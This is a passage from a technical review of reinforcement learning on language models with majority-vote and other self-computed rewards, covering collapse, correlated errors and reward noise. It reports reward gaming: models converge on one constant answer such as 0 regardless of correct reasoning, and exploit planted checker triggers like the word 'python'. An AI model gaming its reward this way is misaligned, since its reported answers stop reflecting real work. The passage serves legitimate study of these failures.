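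Vakada and colleagues tested directly whether the gains carry over to new problems. They froze the original model, trained about 100,000 added parameters on votes over MATH-500, and then tested the model on 4,500 other MATH problems. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 46.3% to 70.9%. Some of this improvement probably comes from better presentation of answers, as with the confidence rewards, but memorising labels for the 500 training problems can't explain it.

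### Longer runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared the vote with an answer key over longer runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 rollouts per problem and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems that were not in the training sets.

| Training problems | Result with the majority vote |
|---|---|
| MATH (12,000) | Peak matched the answer key; collapse after more than two epochs |
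| AIME 1983–2023 (919) | Peak matched the answer key |
| DAPO (17,398) | Peak at about 400–600 steps, at 75% of the answer key's final level, then collapse |

At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on all three sets as it was before training. For the first few hundred steps on DAPO, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with the answer key, so the early test results showed no sign of the coming collapse.

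Each step used 16 problems, so the peak on DAPO came when the model had seen roughly 37% to 55% of the problems, each once. Repetition of the same problems therefore can't be the cause. DAPO is also the hardest of the three sets, so more of the early votes on it were probably wrong. However, Shafayat and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate difficulty from other differences between the datasets.

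When accuracy collapsed, the vote reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original behaviour, ending with nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal under the reward, which depends on consistency whether or not the answer is correct. Always giving the right answer would also be optimal, as would consistently giving a different wrong answer to each problem. Training ends at whichever of these policies is easiest to reach. The constant answer can't have been the initial majority on most problems, so this failure goes beyond the sharpening in the theorem. Changes the model learned on some problems must have spread to the rest.

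He et al. saw the same rise and fall in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On DAPO-17k, training on the vote at first matched or beat training on the answer key. Then the vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and reward accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one such run dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one epoch. Part of that drop occurred because the rollouts' answers became less varied. Once all the rollouts agree, reward accuracy equals the share of problems with a correct label, so the fall in test accuracy is better evidence that the model got worse.

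The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole epoch. This result weighs against reading the margin bound as a reason to sample more. He and colleagues attribute the faster collapse to the stronger majority signal that more rollouts produce. Group size also affects how long training continues. If 95% of rollouts give the majority answer, a group of eight is unanimous about 66% of the time and provides no update, but a group of 32 is unanimous only 19% of the time. Larger groups therefore keep reducing disagreement after smaller ones have mostly stopped.

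Reusing old rollouts was worse still. When He and colleagues split each batch into single-problem updates, so that most updates used rollouts from an outdated version of the model, collapse came within 20 steps. Combining all their most stable settings postponed it to around 1,000 steps, about four epochs. They take this as a sign that the limit is fundamental. It is good evidence that tuning doesn't remove the problem for this model, and weaker evidence about models in general, because models differ a great deal:

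- Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.
- Qwen2.5-1.5B had a reward accuracy near zero by step 200.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

Larger models weren't more stable in these runs. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and OctoThinker-8B failed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version. He et al. turn such differences into a diagnostic called the Model Collapse Step. A reward accuracy near zero is also hard to explain by sharpening on each problem separately, because the initial vote would have had to be wrong on nearly all of them.

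Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite results from three models that together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Sharpening would have this effect, because a model that concentrates on its majority answers becomes more accurate on problems where the majority is right but stops finding right answers that used to be in the minority.

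### Small sets of problems

The same reward did not cause the same model to collapse when He et al. trained it on few enough problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k, for 600 steps per subset, with 32 problems per step.

| Problems in the set | Average passes over each problem | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | No |
| 128 | 150 | No |
| 512 | about 38 | Yes |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Yes |
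| 8,192 | about 2 | Yes |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Yes |

They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems, using three random seeds. The 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. All the runs had the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain the difference. In a separate comparison of whole datasets over one epoch, the larger sets also did worse, but they also involved more training.

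He and colleagues propose that a small set leads the model to overfit those problems without changing how it reasons elsewhere. As evidence, they report that divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. A simpler explanation is that training on the 32 problems may have largely stopped by itself, because the rollouts soon agreed almost completely and a unanimous group provides no update. Both explanations predict a small divergence, so the experiment doesn't favor either one.

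The stability did not depend on correct labels. He et al. chose 32 problems on which a vote among 64 samples picked a wrong answer with more than 40% of the votes. After the first 100 steps of training, none of the pseudo-labels were correct. The model still didn't collapse, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved, possibly because wrong votes on unrelated problems partly cancel out.

This is less reassuring for self-play, where a proposer keeps supplying new problems. In R-Zero, the proposer gets the most reward for problems on which the solver's answers are split. The rollouts therefore never reach agreement on all the problems, so a self-play run resembles a run on the large sets more than one on the set of 32.

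### Asking the question in other words

Eight rollouts from one model are independent in the sense that the margin bound needs, because the model samples each one without seeing the others. But they all come from the same distribution. If a model always solves half of its problems and always makes the same mistake on each of the others, more rollouts on a problem add no information after the first. A vote can catch mistakes of this kind only if some of the votes come from a different source.

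Zhang and colleagues' Co-rewarding, the method with the slowly updated teacher, also has a version that bases its reward on agreement between answers to different phrasings of the same question. In He and colleagues' formula for this approach, a rollout earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one.

Taking a separate vote on each of two wordings of a question should help when the wording causes the mistake. If a model misreads "three times fewer" in one version but gets it right in the other, the two votes differ and the misreading earns at most one point. But a model that applies the wrong formula for compound interest will apply it to both versions, and the mistake earns two points. Because the same weights produce both sets of answers, the second vote does little to catch mistakes that don't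 depend on the wording.

Zhang and colleagues report that Co-rewarding trained stably and beat other self-rewarding methods by 3.31% on average, and by 7.49% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In several cases, it matched or beat training with the answer key. These results suggest that some of the instability comes from mistakes that depend on wording or on sudden changes in the model. They don't show how well the method handles errors that persist when a question is rephrased.

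### Asking other models

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, present RLCCF, a method in which several models vote on the answer to each problem. They use Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which come from four different developers. Each model answers the problem many times, and RLCCF weights each model's votes by its self-consistency, the share of the model's answers that match its most common one. The answer with the highest weighted total becomes the label for all four models.

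The weighting relies on a strong correlation between self-consistency and accuracy on MATH-500, between 0.89 and 0.99 for each of the four models. It also gives a lot of influence to a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. A model's self-consistency is both the share of its votes that go to its most common answer and the weight of those votes, so that answer's score grows with the square of self-consistency. If one model at 0.9 favors a wrong answer, that answer scores 0.81. Two models at 0.6 that agree on the right answer contribute only 0.36 each, or 0.72 in total, so the wrong answer wins. In an unweighted vote, the right answer would have won by 1.2 to 0.9.

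Yuan and colleagues trained on 700 MATH problems and compared RLCCF with running TTRL on each model separately, using average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 40.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 38.48 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.80 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.51 |
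| Vote of all four | 48.70 | 48.06 | 50.90 |

RLCCF's advantage over TTRL on the individual models is between 0.15 and 1.5 points. Before training, the joint vote (last row) was 14 points more accurate than the best single model, so the four models do make different mistakes. Training each model on its own vote improved all of them but slightly lowered the accuracy of their joint vote, as one would expect if each became more likely to repeat its own errors. RLCCF raised the joint vote's accuracy by 2.2 points. Training the models separately can also raise it, as EMPO did by 0.4 points when it rewarded each rollout by the share of the same model's rollouts that agree with it in meaning.

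Yuan and colleagues also argue theoretically that the vote approaches the truth as the number of models grows. They assume that the models' biases are independent and average to zero, on the grounds that the models have different developers, architectures and training data. This assumes most of what the argument is meant to establish. The assumption is also least likely to hold during RLCCF itself, since training all four models on the same labels should make their errors more alike.

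Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the errors of different models are. He had nine frontier models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or neither, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. For *k* models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

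k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between the nine models was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right on about 94%. When all nine models gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time, but it would almost certainly have been correct if the models were independent.

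Judging sentence pairs is quite different from solving mathematics problems. With only three labels, two wrong models often agree by chance, whereas wrong numerical answers can take many values. Some of the pairs were also so ambiguous that the 100 people disagreed about them. But Kohli also found two to two and a half effective votes on two other language-inference datasets and on a test of choosing the better of two responses, so the result doesn't depend on one set of sentences.

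Different models still seem preferable to copies of one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. By Kohli's formula, four voters would be worth about 1.9 independent votes at a correlation of 0.37 and 2.3 at 0.24, so replacing copies with models from other developers would add less than half a vote.

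## Isolated and shared errors

A short argument suggests that no signal computed from a model's own outputs can expose a confident mistake:

1. A vote share or a confidence score depends only on the model's outputs.
2. Two problems can produce the same pattern of outputs even though the favoured answer is right on one and wrong on the other.
3. A rule based on that pattern therefore treats the two problems alike, and rewards the favoured answer on both or on neither.

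In the earlier example, five of eight rollouts agreed on a wrong answer. On some other problem with the same split, the leading answer will be right, but the majority-vote reward gives the five rollouts the same advantage in both cases. Adding a confidence score distinguishes some of these problems, but not those that match on both the split and the score.

The second step is easy to support for rules based on votes. R-Zero's filter accepted only a narrow band of vote shares, and many of the labels that passed it were still wrong. The step is weaker for a rule that uses the whole chain of thought, because two different problems never produce the same text. Such a rule could detect that 384 ÷ 104 is not 3. But that means checking the work, and if the same model does the checking, its judgment can also be confidently wrong.

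The argument concerns single problems, but training can help without rewarding the right answer on every one. If the leading answer is right on 70% of the problems with a given vote share, rewarding it on all of them helps more often than it hurts. But the 70% can't be established without an answer key, and it can change during training, as it did in R-Zero. The average also gives no reason to expect the other 30% to improve. If training only strengthened the model's initial preference on each problem, those mistakes would become permanent.

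Some wrong majority answers don't persist, because what a model learns on one problem can change its majority answer on another. TTRL showed signs of this on AIME 2024, and on MATH-500 it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) bases its reply to the pessimistic argument on this effect. The outputs on a problem may not reveal the model's error, but the model's update also depends on the other problems in the batch.

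### How much a problem's own label matters

Each problem *i* contributes a gradient, the direction in which its rewards push the model's parameters:

gᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∇ log π(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the advantage of rollout *j* and π(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives it. The learning algorithm adds up the gradients of all B problems in the batch and applies the sum, G, to one shared set of parameters. Every problem's gradient therefore also changes the outputs on the others.

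On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's outputs on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for between 0.09% and 0.83% of the change in the outputs on that problem, depending on the model. These percentages understate the effect because the measure of change grows with the square of the step (in the published figures, a step ten times as long gives a value about a hundred times as high). The problem's own share of the movement is about 3% to 9%, and the other problems in the batch still account for most of it.

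Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 problems in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base where the majority answer was wrong but some rollouts were right. They estimated that the vote-based update would still raise the expected ground-truth reward on 82% of these problems. Nearly all of the estimated gain came from training on the other problems in the batch, which contributed as much under vote labels as under correct ones.

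### Shrinkage and misdirection

A wrong label does little harm alone, so what matters is how the harm from many wrong labels adds up. Wilson and colleagues split the vote-based update into a part along the ground-truth update and a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_truth + E⊥.

The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the ground-truth update that the vote fails to deliver. E⊥ is the misdirection, and its relative size is R = ‖E⊥‖ / ‖G_truth‖. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate as long as β stays below 1. Only misdirection turns the update, and the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

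(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²).

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.

Whether misdirection matters in a large batch depends on a fact about adding vectors. If B vectors have a root-mean-square length *s* and an average pairwise alignment ρ, their sum has a squared length of

B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 the length of the sum grows as √B, as in a random walk. With any positive ρ it eventually grows in proportion to B. Let ε be the share of problems with a wrong majority, and let *e* and *g* mark the sideways errors and the ground-truth gradients. Applying the formula to each gives

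R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

Isolated errors, which push in unrelated directions, have ρ_e = 0. The numerator then stays fixed while the denominator grows with the batch, so misdirection shrinks towards zero. Shared errors have ρ_e > 0, so as the batch grows, misdirection approaches a floor of ε (s_e/s_g) √(ρ_e/ρ_g) instead of zero.

The table uses an error rate of 40%, errors and gradients of equal length, and ρ_g = 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on problems with a correct majority. In the last column, the errors have the same alignment as the gradients.

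| Problems in the batch | R, isolated errors | R, shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

With 16 problems, isolated and shared errors are hard to tell apart. With 4,096 problems and no shrinkage, isolated errors would turn the update by 4 degrees and shared errors would turn it by 22.

Wilson and colleagues correctly state that misdirection vanishes for isolated errors at any error rate. This doesn't guarantee that training works at every error rate, because the proposition places no limit on shrinkage. If β reached 1, nothing of the ground-truth update would remain, and if it went above 1, the update would point the wrong way. They measured β to be small in practice but did not prove that it must be.

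### Measurements on five models

To compare rewards fairly, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout, which let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same rollouts. Even two ground-truth updates differ a great deal when they come from different problems, so the researchers split the problems into halves and compared updates across the halves. They also corrected for the noise from sampling a limited number of problems, to estimate the cosine similarity between updates in a very large batch.

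| Model | Truth against truth | Vote against truth | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

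On every model, the vote matched the ground truth about as well as the ground truth matched itself. The corrected estimate of the cosine can exceed 1, even though a true cosine can't.

The errors also looked isolated. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the ground-truth gradients of two problems was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the vote's errors, the corresponding averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what a random reward produced. Cosines this small matter only because a batch contains thousands of pairs.

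Cosines change slowly near 1, so the evidence is less precise than a column of ones suggests. An interval that reaches down to 0.965 allows a systematic deviation of 15 degrees, and one that reaches down to 0.921 allows 23 degrees. The interval rules out deviations of more than about 9 degrees only for the smallest model, which has 636 usable problems.

The main comparison also leaves out every problem on which all 16 rollouts deserve the same reward. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that removes 92 of 256 problems. The model never solves some of these, so the ground-truth reward gives no update on them, while the vote still reinforces a wrong answer. Including the removed problems left the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but raised the misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The update also grew along the ground-truth direction, so the cosine for that batch fell only from 0.93 to about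 0.89.

### The same error rate, in different patterns

Random errors only shrink the update. If the training program flips each ground-truth reward *r* with probability ε, the expected reward becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε and leaves 1 − 2ε times the original update. A flip rate of 20% therefore reduces the expected update by 40% without changing its direction.

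Wilson and colleagues compared this with flips that follow a rule. Using the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right until they had changed the same fraction of rewards.

| Rewards flipped | Cosine with the true update, random flips | Cosine with the true update, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
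| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the length rule pushed the model away from the ground-truth direction, even though about 70% of the rewards were correct. This is the paper's clearest result and another reason not to rely on reward accuracy.

Training can tolerate random errors only up to a point. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a noisy reward by its false-positive rate, the chance of rewarding a wrong answer, and its false-negative rate, the chance of rejecting a right one. Learning depends on J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. When both rates equal ε, J is the factor 1 − 2ε. Gupta and Joshi report that training slows proportionally as J falls toward zero, drifts when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative. Real models don't always follow the formula. In one experiment they describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions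 flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

Systematic errors are most dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the experimenters planted such errors in the checker for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that rewarding any response containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while rewarding any response that opened with "Certainly" held it at 64.3%. When the planted error fired only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The overall error rate predicted none of these outcomes. Self-computed rewards also have such triggers, including repeated phrases that raise average confidence.

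In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, confidence rewards did worse than the vote because they favour the same sort of response on every problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Intuitor's self-certainty reward had a corrected cosine of 0.90 with the ground-truth update, or 0.97 after controlling for response length. With the same control, the cosine was only 0.79 and 0.76 on the two Llama models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the control raised the cosine from 0.54 to 0.96, so nearly all of the shortfall there was connected with length. That fits the trouble Zhao and colleagues had with this model, which kept starting an unrelated problem after finishing the assigned one.

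Errors that align more strongly don't always do more damage. A learned reward model had errors slightly more aligned across problems than the length flips at 20% (0.054 against 0.043), yet its update had a cosine of 0.98 with the true update, compared with 0.29 for the length flips. Aligned errors can do little damage if their shared direction lies mostly along the true update, or if they are small relative to it. Alignment between errors is a warning sign, but the measured angle to the true update is better evidence of damage.

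### What happened in 20 steps

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with the vote and once with the answer key, using 256 problems and 16 rollouts per step. They then tested both models on MATH-500, which barely overlaps with the training problems.

Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. By step 20 of the vote-trained run, which gave the model no correct answers, 13 of these (19.7%) had a correct majority. Drawing new samples from an unchanged model flips only about 7% of answers. Three of the 68 majorities that had been right became wrong during training.

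Part of the repair may come from better presentation of answers. In the first training batch, the program could extract a final answer from only 67% of the responses, and the rest didn't count in the vote. If training mainly taught the model to give answers the program could extract, some correct answers could have gone from minority to majority with no change in the reasoning. The test doesn't distinguish this effect from an improvement in mathematics.

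Training with the answer key still worked better than training on the vote. On all of MATH-500, vote training raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 23.7 points, against 26.2 with the answer key. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with the answer key. Vote training thus achieved about nine-tenths of the answer key's improvement in single attempts but only a quarter of its improvement in the majority answer. The majority answer matters more for self-play because it supplies the labels for further training.

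The labels also had to come from the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the rollouts with the original model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of problems, against 35% for the current model's, but they produced only 63% of the ground-truth component of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's. R-Zero fixes its labels before a phase of 15 solver steps, so it may have a similar loss.

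These results come from one trained model, with two runs per reward up to step 10, and stop at step 20. Even over that stretch, the cosine similarity between the vote and the ground truth on the batch varied, from 0.93 at the start to 0.81 at step 10 and 0.97 at step 20. A second run showed similar signs of trouble at step 10, which Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for. After step 15 the model's outputs became sharply more varied, but they did not analyse this change.

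### Why longer runs still collapse

It is puzzling that the vote ruins models in longer runs if it points in nearly the right direction at every step. He and colleagues saw instability even in Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that Wilson and colleagues trained, so a better model can't explain why the 20-step run went well.

Run length is enough to explain why Wilson and colleagues saw no collapse. They trained for 20 steps of 256 problems, or 5,120 in total. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, and the runs that He and colleagues saw collapse at 180 to 220 steps had used roughly 11,500 to 14,000. Datasets and settings differ, so the counts are only a rough guide, but by this measure Wilson and colleagues stopped before the others saw their peak.

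An early warning sign was that the gap between the average vote reward and true accuracy had already grown from 0.09 to 0.15 in the vote-trained run, while it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in the run with the answer key. He et al. describe the same divergence before collapse.

Something must still change as a run gets longer, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors could accumulate as the model returns to the same problems. The runs described earlier count against this. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked and began to decline during its first pass through DAPO, and He and colleagues' model stayed stable through 600 passes over 32 problems.

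Errors that become more alike are a better candidate. Between steps 3 and 11, Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.030 between the vote's errors at different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the ground-truth gradients. The accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, slightly faster than a random walk with the same step sizes (0.540).

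The paper's formula for adding vectors, applied across steps, is more informative than this exponent. With an average alignment of 0.03, the shared part of the error outweighs the rest after about 33 steps (1/0.03), and the total then grows in proportion to the number of steps. A nine-step window is too short to show this. But the ground-truth signal also accumulates, and it is far better aligned. In a single step, the error was between 0.24 and 0.64 times as large as the signal. If those ratios and both alignments stayed constant, the accumulated error would level off at about 7% to 17% of the accumulated signal. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the small shared component measured early in training isn't enough to ruin a model unless the errors become more alike or the signal weakens.

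When a model collapses to giving the same answer to nearly every problem, as Shafayat and colleagues observed, its errors are shared across problems. The rewards then all push towards that answer, and adding more problems to the batch reinforces the mistake. Nobody in these studies measured how closely errors aligned over the course of a collapse, so it is not known whether alignment rises before accuracy falls or only afterwards.

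A growing share of wrong majorities seems less important. On one fixed set of 256 problems, the number with a wrong majority but at least one correct rollout rose from 41 at the start to 81 at step 20. Misdirection fell from 0.48 to 0.24 over the same period.

### Training on wrong answers

He and colleagues found that training on a mistake can improve the answer to a different problem. They took six problems on which the most confident rollout was mostly wrong and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 epochs, with the average log-probability as the reward. In all six cases, the model's greedy answers to two problems it had not trained on changed from wrong to right.

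Cancellation can't explain this result, because each run contained only one problem. Training on any problem may make a model more decisive in general, which helps wherever its best guess is already good. The two test problems were favourable cases for this, because He and colleagues had earlier seen both go from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. So the experiment shows that gains can transfer from one problem to another, but not how often they do. The gains after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong are better evidence, because they were measured on whole competitions.

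Training on entirely wrong labels improves a model much less than training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers that the same model had produced. An earlier experiment with this data had come within 5% of training on correct labels on MATH-500, which suggested that correct labels hardly mattered. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data with GPT-5 Pro and by hand and found that 16.4% of the "wrong" labels were correct. Either the original answer key had listed only one of several valid answers, or the checking program had missed that two expressions were equal.

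After removing those labels, Zhu and Kang had 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Training on them gave lower accuracy than training on clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. This was no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box. The trained model was still more accurate than the untrained one with a single attempt per problem, but it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems with several attempts. Zhu and Kang blame a confirmation loop, in which the model easily earns rewards for mistakes it was already inclined to make and stops exploring other approaches.

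These results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues. A vote produces both right and wrong labels, so the model can still learn from the right ones when isolated errors cancel. If every label is wrong, there is no correct signal left after the errors cancel, and one would roughly expect the model to learn only formatting. Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

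The agreement is only partial, because Zhu and Kang's labels stayed fixed for three epochs while a vote changes with the model. They also found that algorithms for correcting random noise did not help at a 50% error rate. Those algorithms treat errors as equally likely on any question, but a model's own mistakes cluster on particular ones.

Random labels did even more damage. When the labels were arbitrary whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Randomly flipping 20% of the rewards leaves most right answers with a reward of 1, but an arbitrary number almost never matches the right answer, so the update consists almost entirely of noise.

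### Loosening the link with confidence

With a majority vote, a stronger consensus on a wrong answer makes more of the rewards wrong. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measure this as reward noise, the average difference between the reward given and the ground-truth reward. When the majority is wrong, the noise equals the majority's share of the vote plus the right answer's share. In the earlier example, five of the eight votes were for 12 and two were for the correct 15, so the noise is 7/8.

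They also measured how closely the reward followed the model's own judgement, and whether errors more often rewarded wrong answers or rejected right ones. To separate the three effects, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems, adding controlled errors to correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At equal noise, rewarding wrong answers hurt more than rejecting right ones. Tying the reward more closely to the model's judgement helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

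Tan and colleagues measure which way the errors lean by comparing the ratio of wrongly rejected to wrongly rewarded rollouts with the ratio that random errors would give. On any single problem with a wrong majority, the ratio under majority voting can't fall below that baseline, so the measure never shows too much reward there. The lean they report for majority voting must therefore come from pooling problems, since those with a correct majority raise overall accuracy without contributing any errors.

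One way to reduce the effect of a wrong vote is to reward each rollout by the share of rollouts that agree with it. In the example, this lowers the noise from 0.875 to about 0.59. But even a large drop in reward noise can leave the update almost unchanged, because GRPO rescales the rewards within the group. Here, the wrong answer 12 has its advantage reduced only from +0.77 to +0.76, while the correct answer's advantage moves from −1.29 to −1.07.

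Tan and colleagues' own method, RLER, trains two models together and splits the usual 16 rollouts between them. It averages the two models' answer distributions, then blends a majority-vote reward with a reward based on vote shares, giving the majority vote more weight when the pair is confident. It also drops some rollouts before the update, keeping fewer rollouts with the majority answer when confidence is low. At the end, it merges the two models. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on DAPO.

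| Training reward | Average accuracy, one attempt | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Vote share | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Intuitor | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

On single attempts, RLER came within 1.4 points of training with the answer key. Removing the second model hurt performance more than removing any other component, which supports the idea that a reward should depend less on the model it trains. But every model trained without an answer key, including the one trained with RLER, solved fewer problems within eight attempts than the untrained model, so training had made some correct answers less likely.

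The step that drops rollouts directly tests whether disagreement can identify wrong labels, because it uses vote shares, token probabilities and the differences between two models. It kept an average of 12.0 of 16 rollouts when the joint majority was right and 11.3 when the majority was wrong. The selection did change which rollouts remained, and reward noise on problems with a wrong majority fell from 65.5% to 50.5%, which left about half of the reward signal on those problems wrong.

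## Agreed answers and unchecked reasoning

So far, an error has meant a wrong final answer. But a solver can also reach the right answer through faulty steps, or reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. Here, reasoning is sound if every step is correct. The table shows how the majority-vote reward treats each combination of sound or unsound reasoning with a right or wrong answer.

| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward if the right answer wins the vote | Reward if a wrong answer wins |
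|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Unsound | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0 | 1 if it gives that answer |
| Unsound | Wrong | 0 | 1 if it gives that answer |

The reward does not depend on the reasoning. A solver can reason soundly and still give a wrong answer when its last line doesn't follow from the rest, for instance when it works out a price correctly and then reports the discount.

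Faulty steps can lead to the right answer when two mistakes cancel. For example, 27 × 4 − 18 × 3 is 108 − 54 = 54, and both multiplications involve carrying a 2. A solver that carries a 3 both times gets 118 − 64, which is also 54. Suppose that five of eight rollouts multiply correctly, two carry a 3 both times, and one carries a 3 only in the first multiplication and answers 64. The five correct rollouts and the two with both mistakes each get an advantage of +0.38, while the one with a single mistake gets −2.65.

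An answer key would give the same rewards here. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this counts as an error depends on what the reward should measure. If it should measure valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive. On other problems, a key and a vote can give different rewards. For example, on 27 × 4 + 18 × 3, carrying a 3 instead of a 2 in both multiplications gives 182 instead of 162. An answer key would give that rollout no reward, but a vote would reward it if enough rollouts made the same mistake.

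### Correct derivations that end in zero

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the majority vote to train Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. They took the vote among 16 rollouts per question and used eight of them for the update. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

Rahman and colleagues published two rollouts from step 846. In the first, the problem was to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 using 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that this takes 0.2 moles of sucrose, or 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. In the second, the problem was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a friction of *k* times its speed. The model correctly derived τ₀/k but again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because all the rollouts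 agreed on 0. According to the researchers, the model had learned to answer 0 whatever the question.

Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse to a single answer. The two rollouts add that a model can still reason correctly after such a collapse. To earn the full reward, it only had to change the last few tokens, so nothing in the reward required the derivation to get better or worse. With every rollout in agreement, the vote could no longer pull the model back. (Two examples don't show how often its reasoning was still correct.)

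A checker could catch this failure without knowing the right answer by comparing 68.4 with 0. But rewarding a match between the reasoning and the answer wouldn't be enough, because a model could also earn that reward by writing a bad derivation that ends in 0.

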